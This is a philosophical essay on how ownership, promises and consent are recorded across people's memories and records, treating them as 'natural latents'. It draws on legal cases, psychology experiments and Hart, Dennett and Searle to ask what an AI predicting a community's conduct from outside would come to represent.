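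Robert Torrens introduced a different system in South Australia in 1858, and many other places have since adopted versions of it. Under a Torrens system, the law generally treats the entry in the register as settling who the owner is. In *Frazer v Walker*, a New Zealand case that the Privy Council decided in 1967, a woman had forged her husband's signature on a mortgage of property they owned together. When nobody repaid the loan, the lenders sold the property to Walker, who registered his purchase and kept the property despite the forgery. Torrens systems usually compensate people who lose land this way. Some other registers allow officials to undo more mistakes. In England and Wales, for instance, the original owner sometimes gets the land back.

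With deeds, the owner S is a function of the practice K and a long series of past events G, S = f(K, G), and some uncertainty about those events always remains. A conclusive register replaces G with the current entry, so anyone who reads the entry knows who owns the land. But a forger can then change who owns the land, whereas with deeds he could only change what people believed about who owned it.

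The register also puts the evidence of ownership in one place. The registered owner is a natural latent over certified copies of the entry, since any one copy is enough to identify him. He may not be a natural latent over the conduct of the neighbours, who have watched Ann plough the field for years and would all say she owns it. When the entry conflicts with what the neighbours believe, the law follows the entry.

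Evidence kept in one place is easier to destroy. The Great Chicago Fire of 1871 burned Cook County's official land records. Private firms that checked titles for buyers saved many of their own summaries and indexes from the fire, and in 1872 Illinois passed a law that let courts use such material to re-establish who owned what. Without these private records, the courts would have had to rely much more on papers owners had at home and on who was living where.

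Most property has no register. If Ann lends Ben a coat and they later disagree about whether it was a gift, their memories may be the only evidence. Ownership of the coat is then as poorly recorded as a private balance, although both of them understand what it means to own a coat.

### Who had it first

The traveller could learn what the threads meant only by assuming that owners usually milk their own cows. First possession may be a better starting point, since people in many societies accept that whoever first takes something unowned has a claim to it.

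Young children seem to reason this way. In *Determining Who Owns What* (2008), Ori Friedman and Karen Neary told preschoolers stories in which one child plays with a toy and then another does. Three- and four-year-olds tended to infer, without being told whose toy it was, that it belonged to the first child. They were not simply equating ownership with possession, because the second child had the toy last.

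The cross-cultural evidence is weaker. In *Ownership Reasoning in Children Across Cultures* (2014), Philippe Rochat and colleagues showed disputes between two dolls over an object to 176 children aged three and five, from seven very different communities on three continents. The children's judgments were most consistent when one doll had made the object, and varied more across communities when one had touched it first. Patricia Kanngiesser, Federico Rossano and Michael Tomasello found that children in a small-scale culture were late to treat the first possessor of an object as its owner (*Late Emergence of the First Possession Heuristic: Evidence From a Small-Scale Culture*, 2015). Children may therefore learn part of this rule from the people around them.

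Even adults who accept the rule can disagree about what counts as possession. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case from 1805, Post was chasing a fox with his hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court gave the fox to Pierson because a chase alone is not possession. A dissenting judge would have left the matter to the customs of hunters. Whalers had such customs, which varied with the prey. In some fisheries, a whale belonged to a ship only while it was attached to the ship's line. In others, a harpoon in the whale was enough if the crew kept up the chase.

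First possession is therefore an imperfect clue, but a traveller doesn't need a perfect one. Suppose the first person to hold a cow is still its owner 80% of the time, independently for each cow, and the traveller can find out who that person was. She compares this with the colour of the thread, as she did with the milkers, and goes with the majority. She is wrong about the meaning of the colours 5.8% of the time after five cows, and 1.2% of the time after eleven.

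The calculation works because the exceptions are scattered. But a whole community may follow a different rule. Pufendorf said that some societies give every wild animal to the owner of the land where it was caught. If the traveller relied on first possession there, she would misjudge who owned one animal after another, and each new case would make her more confident of the wrong answer.

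## Are promises and consent recorded widely enough to count?

The general practices of promising and consenting are recorded widely enough, but many particular promises and consents are not. Almost everyone makes promises, complains about broken ones and asks permission, so an observer can learn how promising and consent work from almost anyone's history. But a particular promise may be recorded only in two people's memories, and a particular consent may be recorded only in the mind of the person who gave it.

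Property leaves more traces than a promise does, partly because it binds more people. If Ann owns a cow, everyone else has to leave it alone, so everyone has a reason to find out whose it is. But when she promises Ben a calf, she owes it only to him, and their neighbours can usually ignore the promise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the rights that a promise creates "special rights", because they hold only between the parties.

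### Two memories of a calf

Suppose Ann and Ben talk alone in a field. A third person, who knows only that they talked, thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann promised Ben a calf. Ann and Ben each have a 95% chance of remembering correctly whether she did, independently of each other.

Asking either person leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty, the same as looking at one gate in the village of forgetful households. Mediation again holds exactly, because their mistakes are independent. The promise is therefore a rough natural latent over the two memories, for people who know what a promise is. But the village had 50 households to check, while here there are only two people, and asking both still leaves 0.12 bits, mostly because they disagree roughly one time in ten.

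| | Doubt after asking Ann | Doubt after asking Ben | Doubt after asking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both remember correctly 95% of the time | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Ben has forgotten the conversation | 0.286 bits | 1 bit | 0.286 bits |
| Ben says she promised, whatever happened | 0.286 bits | 1 bit | 0.286 bits |
| Each has a 20% chance of misremembering, but only in their own favour | 0.39 bits | 0.39 bits | 0.2 bits |

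The redundancy error is the larger of the first two figures in each row. If Ben forgets the promise, the error rises to a full bit even if Ann remembers exactly what she said, because no informative variable can be redundant across two memories when one is blank. A village can lose one household with almost no loss of redundancy, but a private promise needs both memories.

A corrupted memory can do as much damage as a missing one. If Ben would claim the calf whatever Ann had said, a judge learns nothing from his claim. With the milder bias in the last row, Ann and Ben agree in 80% of cases, and then they are both right. In the other 20%, Ben says she promised and Ann says she didn't, and a judge who has heard them both is just as unsure as before.

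Private promises depend heavily on two people, but other promises have many more witnesses. All the guests at a wedding remember the couple's vows, and a government's promise to repay a bond is recorded in the accounts of everyone who bought one.

### Does a promise need a practice?

The figures above are based on the assumption that everyone knows what a promise is. Whether an observer needs to learn this from the community depends on what makes promises binding.

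David Hume thought it mysterious that someone could create an obligation just by expressing a will to have one. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he compared it to transubstantiation, in which a form of words and an intention are supposed to change the nature of an object. He argued that promises depend on a human convention, and that people who had never lived in society couldn't make them even if they could read each other's thoughts.

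John Rawls made a similar point in 1955 with the rules of baseball. A player can hit a ball and run round a field anywhere, but he can hit a home run only where people play baseball. Likewise, people can make promises only where there is a practice of promising. Rawls later based the duty to keep promises on fairness. In Liberman's (2020) summary of his view, someone who breaks a promise free-rides on a valuable social practice.

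The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) distinguishes the claim that promises can't exist without a convention from the claim that the convention explains why people must keep them. Hobbes accepted only the second. He thought people could transfer rights to each other by an act of will, but that an agreement both sides had yet to carry out became void on any reasonable suspicion unless a state could enforce it. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) uses "convention" more broadly than Lewis did, to include some social practices that don't solve a coordination problem.

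T. M. Scanlon denies that the wrong of breaking a promise depends on a practice. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines two strangers on opposite banks of a river. One has lost a spear and the other a boomerang, and each weapon has landed on the other stranger's bank. The spear's owner leads the other stranger to expect the boomerang back in return for the spear. When the spear arrives, its owner picks it up and walks away without returning the boomerang. Scanlon thinks he has wronged the other stranger, although they had no practice of making agreements. In his view, people who deliberately assure someone that they will do something, knowing that the other person wants that assurance, must normally do it. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that for Scanlon this follows from general moral principles about how we may deceive others, with promising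 as one special case.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that this explanation is circular. The second stranger should expect the boomerang only if he has a reason to think the first will return it. If that reason is the first stranger's obligation, the obligation doesn't exist until the second stranger already has the expectation. A practice of promising could supply the reason, because people would know that others usually keep their word. Kolodny and Wallace therefore combine the two views, arguing that a practice helps make promises possible and that something like Scanlon's principle adds to their force.

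Because of the dispute, an outside observer also has to find out what happened between Ann and Ben (G). As with the forged deed, her doubt about whether Ann owes Ben a calf can't exceed her doubt about the practice (K) plus the doubt she would still have about G if she knew K.

If Hume and Rawls are right, K includes the practice of promising. An observer from a society without that practice could write down every word Ann and Ben said and still not know that Ann owed Ben anything.

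If Scanlon is right, K can include much less about the village. The observer needs to know how the villagers convey an intention, but her own experience lets her understand wanting an assurance, giving one and relying on it. However, G now includes what Ann intended, what Ben expected and what each knew about the other's state of mind, and hardly anyone else has evidence of what they were thinking.

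The two views would also lead her to count different events. Suppose Ann has broken so many promises that Ben doesn't believe her when she promises again. For Rawls, Ann has promised because she followed the rules of the practice, but she hasn't assured Ben of anything. Liberman calls a case "marginal" for a theory if it can't easily explain why the promise has any moral force, and this case looks marginal for Scanlon's theory.

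Even within one society, people recognise different rules of promising in different contexts, such as commercial contracts, as Ronquist observes in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*. An observer who had only watched friends make plans could therefore misjudge what two companies owed each other.

### Separating the promise from the expectation

A promise usually creates an expectation in the recipient, so it is hard to tell whether the promise or the expectation affects what people do. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the two by giving people new partners after they had made promises.

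Vanberg recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, for six sessions of eight rounds each. In every round, pairs of students exchanged short messages by computer. The computer then gave one student in each pair a choice. She could keep 14 euros and leave her partner nothing, or take 10 euros and give her partner a five-in-six chance of 12 euros. Vanberg called the generous choice "Roll". Most students had promised in their messages to choose it.

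Before choosing, half of the deciding students got a new partner. They knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, which they did in 96% of cases. Their partners didn't know whether a switch had happened. A partner who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect a generous choice whether the decision was made by the person who had promised or by a stranger.

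| Deciding students who had made a promise | Chose Roll | What they thought their partner expected (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner | 73% | 0.80 |
| New partner, who had received a promise from someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| New partner, who had received no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

The small difference in expectations between the first two rows was not statistically significant, but the difference in behaviour was. Students thought that new partners who had received promises expected more than those who hadn't, yet they treated both about equally. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own word, beyond any wish not to disappoint others.

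This result is consistent with Scanlon's view that people must honour assurances they have given, since a student with a new partner had given that partner none. It counts against the simpler theory that people keep promises only because they would feel guilty about disappointing an expectation, whoever created it. Ismayilov describes continuing disagreement over that theory. In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied how much recipients of promises could expect, and found that promisors did respond to those expectations. People may care both about having promised and about how far the other person is relying on them.

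The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a student's choice reveals about whether she promised. Among students who kept their partners, 73% of those who had promised chose Roll, compared with 52% of those who hadn't. An observer who initially thinks a student is equally likely to have promised or not, and then sees only her choice, still has 0.97 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. The 52% figure comes from only 75 decisions, and students who avoided making promises may have differed in other ways, but the choice clearly reveals very little.

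The messages reveal far more. Vanberg asked a student assistant to read them and record which ones contained a promise. The assistant could do this because he or she knew what counts as a promise. Someone unfamiliar with the practice of promising could not have sorted the same messages.

An observer might need a great many cases to learn the practice of promising from kept promises alone. But people also apologise for breaking promises, make excuses, complain, and release each other, which they seldom do over a prediction that turned out wrong. Most adults have seen dozens of these responses, so the main rules of promising are approximately a natural latent over people's histories, as the meaning of white thread was. Given the practice, a private promise is only roughly a natural latent, and only while both people remember it.

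### Where to look for consent

Consent also changes what people owe each other. Pozen and Levinson (2026) describe it as a foundation of the American legal system, where it separates neighbourliness from trespass and enforceable contracts from non-binding promises. David Owens treats promising and consenting as related powers. Ann's promise gives Ben some authority over what she does, while her consent permits him to do something that would otherwise wrong her, such as taking away her plough.

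Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind, an act that communicates permission, or a combination of the two. Sommers notes in *Commonsense Consent* (2020) that some legal systems look for a willing state of mind, while others look for an expression of it, such as saying yes or nodding.

Suppose Ben asks to take the plough, and Ann answers in front of two neighbours. If consent is a communicative act, her answer determines whether she consented. All four heard it, so any of them can report it, and the answer explains why their reports agree. For people who know the language and customs, consent is then close to a natural latent over those four memories. If Ann and Ben had been alone, her answer would be recorded no better than a private promise.

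If consent is a state of mind, only Ann knows it directly. The others know only what she said, and people sometimes say yes when they are unwilling. Suppose that willing and unwilling people are equally common, and that 5% of each give the wrong answer. Someone who hears Ann's answer then has 0.286 bits of uncertainty about her willingness, and fifty listeners together have the same amount. Because everyone heard the same answer, consent in this sense fails both conditions by that amount, as with the village rumour.

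If consent requires both willingness and its expression, hearing Ann say no is enough to know that she hasn't consented, but hearing her say yes leaves the same 0.286 bits of doubt. Ann might also be willing to let Ben take the plough but tell no one. On the first view she has then consented, though nobody else can know it, and on the other two she hasn't.

Another difficulty is that Ann can often withdraw consent whenever she likes, whereas she usually can't take back a promise unless Ben releases her. People who correctly remember that she consented at noon may be wrong about whether she still consents an hour later.

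### When someone lies to get a yes

People can disagree about whether Ann consented even when they know everything that happened, including what she said and wanted. Sommers tested this with stories in which one person lies to get another to agree to something.

She asked American adults to read the stories online. In each, one person has made clear that they would refuse under a certain condition, but says yes after another person lies about that condition. For example, a patient named Marvin would refuse ankle surgery if his insurance didn't cover it. His surgeon knows it doesn't, but tells him it does. Participants rated whether Marvin had consented on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

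| The lie | Participants | Average rating of consent |
|---|---|---|
| A married man tells a woman who won't sleep with married men that he is single | 100 | 77 |
| A surgeon says that insurance will cover an operation | 97 | 67 |
| Police searching for guns say they are looking for drugs | 58 | 82 |
| A researcher misstates the purpose of a study | 51 | 73 |
| A seller says that a house has no termites | 48 | 73 |

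Participants still thought the lying was wrong, and rated the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness. A separate nationally representative sample also judged that there was consent in all five situations, with no significant difference between them.

To check whether participants took "consent" to mean just saying yes, Sommers told 111 other people that a man had persuaded a woman to sleep with him, either by lying about his marriage or by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret. The woman agreed in both versions, but the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat.

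In another study, participants read about a surgeon who, while operating on a patient's ankle, also removed a bunion from her other foot. Some read that she had refused the second operation because of its cost, and others that he had lied about the cost to get her to agree. The average rating was 8 for the refusal and 42 for the lie. Participants who read about the lie also thought he deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes. Still, 42 is below the middle of the scale, so people don't always treat a deceived patient as having clearly consented.

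Three stories, tested on 604 people in all, suggest that most people think a lie undermines consent if it changes what the activity basically is. In one story, a professor examines a volunteer named Brett in front of medical students, and Brett cares mainly about whether the students learn something. In one version the professor lies about that, and in the other he says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead. Participants saw less consent in the second version, although they recognised that the choice of body part mattered less to Brett. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), Sommers looks for a way to measure what is "essential" to an activity without asking about consent, since otherwise the explanation would be circular.

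The usual legal principle is stricter. A lie about something that mattered to the decision makes consent invalid. By that standard, Marvin's surgeon has no permission to operate. In contract law, the buyers of the house with termites could cancel the sale if they had reasonably relied on the seller's word.

American courts don't apply the principle consistently. Most states don't treat sex obtained by a lie as rape, and judges have declined to treat undercover reporters as trespassers. Courts can also treat similar lies differently, as two New York cases show. In 1888 John De Leon was guilty of kidnapping because he had lured a young woman onto a ship to Panama by offering her a job as a governess, when he meant her to work in a brothel. Two years later, a young man boarded a ship to Mexico for railway work at 35 dollars a month and found that it paid one Mexican dollar. The court called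 this "a shabby trick, but not a crime". The distinction that Sommers's participants drew would separate the two cases, because the man did get the kind of work he had agreed to, while the woman wasn't going to be a governess.

This is a problem for natural latents because K now differs between people in the same community. If 80% of Ann's neighbours think that a deceived person consents, an observer who asks 25 of them can be very confident of the majority's opinion, but a court could still rule the other way, and asking more neighbours can't settle which rule applies. "Consent" seems to refer to at least two variables here, as "money" did for old dollar bills, although these variables have the same value when nobody lies.

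The popular version of consent may be easier to observe. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that people's judgments of valid consent depend on whether someone has the capacity to make autonomous decisions, not on whether they used it. Bystanders can often tell that Marvin is a sober adult, but they are much less likely to know what his surgeon told him about insurance, or that he would otherwise have refused.

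The practice of consent is therefore approximately a natural latent in ordinary cases, where people share the rules about who must ask whom and what counts as a yes, but it is a poor one in cases of deception. A particular act of consent can meet the two conditions if several people witnessed it, but a private willingness to agree meets neither with respect to what other people saw and heard.

### Signatures, witnesses and forms

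Courts often have to decide years later whether someone made a promise or gave consent, when the people involved have reasons to remember it differently. Formalities help by adding records at the time. England's Statute of Frauds of 1677, for example, made some agreements, including sales of land, unenforceable without signed written evidence.

When Ann and Ben each told the version that suited them, the judge had 1 bit of uncertainty about the promise. If a neighbour with no stake in the calf overheard them and remembers correctly 95% of the time, the neighbour's testimony reduces that to 0.286 bits. If Ann and Ben instead each keep a signed copy, and each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, either copy leaves only 0.011 bits. The promise is then a good natural latent over the copies, and it survives even if Ann and Ben both forget it.

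More witnesses don't help if nobody can tell whether Ann's words were a promise. "I'll bring you a calf in spring" could be a promise or a plan. If listeners are 90% sure it was a promise, they have 0.47 bits of uncertainty even if they all remember every word. Roman law dealt with this through the *stipulatio*, a set question and answer such as "Do you promise? I promise". Anyone who knew the formula could tell that the person answering had taken on an obligation.

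The American lawyer Lon Fuller argued in 1941 that formalities such as seals, signatures and notarisation provide evidence. They also make people think before committing themselves and channel agreements into recognised forms, as Temple Law School's *A Fuller Understanding of Contractual Commitment* summarises. In terms of the limit above, evidence reduces doubt about what happened (G), and a recognised form reduces doubt about what it counted as (K). Caution affects the event itself, since someone who has to sign before a notary may decide not to promise.

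A signature is much weaker evidence that someone understood a document than that they signed it. *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) reports that most people regard consent to standard terms as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms, but would hold consumers to both. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) found that people intuitively treat a contract as the final word even if a seller lied to get the signature. Telling people about laws against such deception weakened this intuition but did not remove it.

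Asking for consent in writing can also change the consent. *Forms of Commitment* (Sommers and Bohns, 2026) reports three experiments comparing written and spoken requests. People asked in writing for permission to search their phones felt more pressure to agree than people asked aloud. Participants also regarded written consent as more binding, and gave less weight to spoken consent once a written form was involved. Sommers and Bohns think consent forms remind people of contracts, although the two have different purposes.

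A consent form's resemblance to a contract matters most when someone changes her mind. A patient who signs a form on Monday can normally refuse the operation on Tuesday, but she may not realise this if she thinks of the form as a contract. If she does refuse, every copy of the form in the hospital's files will still show that she agreed.

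## What would an AI find if it modelled the practice from outside?

An AI that accurately predicted how villagers behave would usually contain the information about who owns each cow, even if nobody had explained ownership to it. It might not store this information in a separate variable, and it wouldn't have to treat ownership as a reason to leave other people's cows alone. Philosophers have imagined several observers roughly like this, who can predict what people do but still miss something about it.

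### Martians, football and traffic lights

Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who know enough physics to predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) has them watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that Martians who don't notice this have missed a real pattern in the world.

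Dennett's subject is belief and desire, but an order for shares is also an institutional fact. Searle made a similar point about institutions in *Speech Acts* (1969), where he imagined trained observers who describe American football without mentioning its rules. They discover a law of "periodic clustering". At regular intervals, people in shirts of the same colour gather in a rough circle, then form lines that run into each other. Searle accepts that such laws could be accurate but denies that they describe football, because the observers have no concept of a touchdown, a point or being offside.

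*Constitutive and Regulative Rules* discusses another example from the same book, in which twenty-two men make all the physical movements of a football match. Searle holds that if there were no rules of football, they would not be playing it. If the movements are identical, no model of them could distinguish playing football from not playing it. In practice, an observer could learn a lot from what happens when something goes wrong. After a dropped catch, players in a match carry on from wherever the rules put the ball, while actors filming a match do another take.

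In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart describes an observer of a busy street who has learned that traffic very probably stops when the light turns red. The observer treats the light as a sign of what drivers will do, as clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers treat it as a reason to stop, and they think a driver who ignores it deserves criticism. Hart says the drivers see the rule from the "internal point of view", while the observer takes an extreme "external" one.

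Hart thinks the observer could learn which actions provoke a hostile reaction and live among these people without getting into trouble. The observer's outlook is close to that of members of the society who reject its rules and only want to avoid punishment.

Hart also allows for a less extreme external observer, who reports that a group accepts a rule without accepting it himself. For example, an atheist can accurately explain what a religion forbids. The lecture notes *Hart's positivism* emphasise that even someone outside a practice must understand that its rules have this internal side. An AI could therefore represent people's acceptance of a rule without accepting the rule, as an anthropologist can.

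### What the AI's model must contain

Suppose an AI has watched one village long enough that its predictions about two parts of the villagers' conduct are right for that village's practice. If either part alone reveals a status to people who know the practice, and the AI's latent explains the connection between the parts, then "Mediator Determines Redund" applies to the AI as it did to the villagers. The AI's latent determines the status to within the same ε_med + 2ε_red bits. The AI doesn't need a variable for the practice, because the practice is constant in this village and has already shaped the AI's predictions. The status only has to be redundant, not a natural latent.

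Suppose the stockbroker is equally likely to buy or sell, and there are 1,000 equally likely ways of placing each order. The exchange's response reveals which order he placed but depends on nothing else about his movements. The order then carries 1 bit of information. A Martian who used the complete movement as a latent would track log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits, only one of which would help him predict the exchange's response.

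The Martian's model contains the order, since anyone who knew the movement and the practice could work it out. The Martian hasn't lost any information about Dennett's pattern, but he hasn't grouped together the movements that have the same effect, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that he ever will.

The difference affects how many labelled examples we need to read the order off the Martian's model. If the model stores only the order, as one of two values, a single labelled example shows which value means "buy". If it stores the movements without grouping them, we might need a label for each of the 2,000 movements. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they heard the word. An AI that had grouped conduct as people do could likewise learn the word "owner"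 from a few examples.

The theorem relates the information in one variable to the information in another, so it doesn't determine what the AI does with what it learns. An AI could know exactly who owns each cow and still not respect that ownership, just as a cattle thief may.

### Can an outsider detect a reason?

Hart's extreme observer predicts only how the traffic moves. If he also had to predict what people said, he would find it harder to ignore the rule. *What's in a Game?* (Kwak, 2017) quotes Hart's remark that the difference between following a rule and merely behaving alike "shows itself linguistically", in words such as "must", "should" and "ought". People tell a driver who ran a red light that he should have stopped, but they don't say anything like that to a driver who usually takes the coast road and one day takes a different route.

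The reproach, the fine and the driver's apology are separate acts that tend to occur together. An AI that predicted all three would need a latent to explain why they coincide, and a natural candidate is whether the driver broke a rule. The AI could then distinguish rules from habits as reliably as the drivers do, without being inclined to stop at red lights itself.

An AI that could predict only punishment would not always know who had a duty. Hart points out that a man can have a duty to report for military service even if he has bribed the police and has no chance of being caught. Suppose 100 men stay at home, of whom 50 are exempt and 50 owe service. Ten of those who owe service have paid bribes, so the authorities punish only the other 40. Someone who knows only which men were punished still has 0.39 bits of uncertainty, on average, about whether a man owed service, because ten of the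 60 unpunished men did.

An AI would need to distinguish the ten from the 50 who were exempt if it also predicted what the neighbours called each man, or whom a less corrupt government would later put on trial. So whether an outside model contains an obligation depends on how much of people's conduct it has to predict.

### When the AI has only words

An AI that sees the signs of a status but not the conduct that goes with them may learn nothing about the status, as with the threads in the village. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller describe a related problem. Two people live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other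 islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, because it doesn't know what any of the words refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

The octopus would still know more than the traveller who saw only threads. If several villagers mention by telegraph that Bess is Ann's cow, the messages redundantly record the owner's name. The theorem applies as before if we treat the messages as the parts, so any latent that explained why they agree would determine that the name "Ann" goes with the name "Bess".

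The octopus has no way to connect the names to an actual woman and cow. With ten villagers, there are 3,628,800 ways to match names to people, so the octopus starts with about 22 bits of uncertainty. If it learned which five names belonged to women, and could tell the women from the men, 14,400 ways would remain, or about 14 bits. Each further link between words and the world would reduce the uncertainty again.

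Dennett describes the same narrowing with a thermostat. A simple thermostat's internal states could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say they are about heat. He then imagines giving it a way to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device would work in fewer other settings. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, though Dennett says others always remain possible in principle.

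An AI that has only words loses more with some statuses than with others. One islander's promise to the other is made in messages, so the octopus has a record of the whole event and can also read any thanks or complaints that follow. It can't check whether the promised coconuts arrived. With property, the octopus has the owner's name but couldn't find the plot of land, so it couldn't avoid trespassing.

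### Other ways to miss a status

The theorem also requires the AI and the villagers to divide the world into the same parts. Suppose an AI sorts its observations by cow instead of by household. All the threads and milking for Bess form one part, and those for another cow form a second. If the cows' owners are independent of each other and the AI already knows what the colours mean, the parts share no information. An empty latent therefore mediates perfectly between them, but it contains no information about who owns Bess.

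If the AI sorted the same observations by household, it would need a latent for Bess, because all the households agree about her. When it sorts by cow, its record of Bess still includes her threads, but it has no reason to look for a hidden fact behind them.

Very fine-grained prediction causes a similar problem. An AI that learned to predict the position of the stockbroker's hand a tenth of a second from now would rely mostly on the hand's present position and speed. It could not tell from either moment alone whether he was buying or selling, so the order is not redundant across the two moments, and a latent that explained the connection between them would not have to contain it. The AI would have a reason to represent the order only if it had to predict something further away, such as the broker's next conversation or the response of the exchange.

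The most extreme Martian, who knows where every particle is and where it will go, escapes the theorem in another way. He has no uncertainty, so every entropy is zero, and a latent with a single possible value meets both conditions. It "determines" who owns Bess only trivially, because he is already sure of that and everything else. He also fails the requirement that both agents make the same predictions, because the villagers aren't certain what their neighbours will do.

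Finally, a status may have too few traces for the theorem to guarantee that the AI contains it, though the AI still might. For a yes-or-no status with even odds, the bound is useless once each part leaves half a bit of doubt about the status, which happens when a part is misleading about 11% of the time.

An AI also gains less from learning about a status that few people record. In the village of 50 forgetful households, an AI that treated the households' threads as unrelated would need about 35 more bits, on average, to record the threads for one cow than an AI that knew they had a common cause. For a private promise that two people each remember with 95% accuracy, the same mistake adds about 0.55 bits. An AI with limited memory could therefore learn to track cows but ignore most private promises.

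### Is a practice like snow?

People who have never come across snow probably have no concept of it, but they quickly recognise it as a distinct kind of thing if they move somewhere snowy. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, John Wentworth's proposal that many kinds of minds will converge on the same concepts because of the world's structure. On this view, a mind without a concept of snow may only be missing data. The same could be true of an AI that had no concept of ownership because it had never observed people who owned things.

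Harwood disagrees in *Abstractions are not Natural*. He argues that minds that share concepts do so almost entirely because they are alike. They need similar senses, surroundings, goals, and limits on memory and processing. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't develop the concept "blue", and an isolated islander has no concept of a laptop.

He illustrates the last two with a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white. A player scores for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and can change the colour of one square at a time. A program with plenty of memory could have a separate rule for each square and colour, 72 in all, and play perfectly without a concept of "top half". A program with little memory could manage with four rules, but only by grouping the squares into halves. If the player instead scored for a white border and a black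 centre, a short program would group the squares into those regions rather than into halves.

In the discussion under the post, a defender of the hypothesis agrees that a mind can do without natural abstractions, but says that simulating everything in physical detail would take far more computing power or data, possibly exponentially more. The defender doesn't think that minds need similar goals to converge on the same abstractions, as long as their goals call for fairly general abilities. If such minds didn't converge, that would count as evidence against the hypothesis.

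Dennett's examples suggest how much a predictor would lose by ignoring institutions. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid Soviet agent, people could immediately predict that the president would consult the cabinet and suspend the secretary, that reporters would write about it, and that readers would send letters about the editorials. Dennett doubts that any practical extension of physics could predict this sequence. Nearly every step depends on somebody's office or job, so a predictor that ignored institutions would lack a very efficient summary.

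In another reply to Harwood, two players with different goals share the same board. Each has to predict what the other will do, so the player who cares about halves has a reason to learn about borders and centres. An AI working among people is in much the same position. Its goals may not involve property, but it will predict a farmer badly if it doesn't know which cows he thinks are his. An AI that only forecasts the weather over the village has no such reason to learn about property, so Harwood's objection holds in that case.

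Harwood answers that people did learn what honeybees' dances mean, but only after years of study by researchers who specifically wanted to know. He thinks it is misleading to say that minds "naturally converge" on a concept if one of them has to set out to learn the other's. This is a fair objection to the wording, but it leaves open whether an outsider can learn a practice. The researchers worked out the dances without being bees or having any use for nectar.

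An observer can therefore learn a practice, as it can learn snow, from enough exposure, but the exposure has to be of the right kind. An observer can tell snow from rain by looking, but nothing in the look of a white thread connects it to Ann rather than Ben, so the observer also has to see who milks the cows.

The general idea of ownership may be closer to snow than its local signs are. One reader in the same discussion pointed out that if human culture started again, people would probably not reinvent the metre but would still have the concept of distance. They would probably choose different coloured threads too. It is less certain that they would still have owners, because ownership, unlike distance, doesn't exist without people.

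### Does learning a practice require taking part?

Dennett argues that his Martians must have the concept of belief. If they make theories and communicate, they have to think of themselves as having beliefs, even if they never notice that humans have them too. There is no similar argument for property or money, because an intelligent being could live alone, own nothing and still do physics.

In one version of the story, however, a Martian competes with a human to predict what will follow a telephone call. A husband tells Mrs Gardner that he is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same by calculating the path of every particle, including those in a car that the husband brakes to avoid. Dennett admits, as a flaw in the story, that the Martian must treat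 his opponent as someone with beliefs in order to bet against him. The bet also requires a practice of betting, in which the loser owes the winner something, so the Martian is no longer a pure outsider once he makes it.

People who have spent years with a practice notice more. *What kind of social knowledge does a football coach have?* (2007) compares an expert and an untrained observer watching the same play. The untrained observer reports that the centre seems to have slipped and the pass was complete. The expert sees much more at a glance because he knows the game, the players' habits and the common tactics. Many coaches used to play, but a dedicated spectator could learn most of these things from the stands. Even the untrained observer knows what a complete pass is, unlike Searle's observers.

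Taking part provides evidence that is hard to get by watching. Suppose the villagers break a certain rule only once in 1,000 dealings. An outsider has to watch 1,000 dealings, on average, before seeing how they respond to a breach, and until then may be unable to tell the rule from a habit. A newcomer who breaks the rule by mistake once in every ten dealings will see the response after about ten, on average. People also tell members of their community things they wouldn't say in front of a stranger, including what they have promised each other.

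But this is an advantage in collecting evidence, and an outsider could get some of the same evidence by experiment. The traveller could put the wrong thread on a gate and see who complained. She would be interfering in the practice without accepting its rules, like a spy who follows local customs to avoid attention.

Some legal philosophers think understanding a practice takes more than evidence. According to Kwak, Ronald Dworkin argued that nobody can say what the law is without seeing its moral and political point and endorsing that point in their own interpretation. Hart and Andrei Marmor disagree. Marmor compares law to chess, which people can describe accurately without thinking it worth playing. Someone describing chess needs to know the rules and what players are trying to achieve, but can stay neutral about both.

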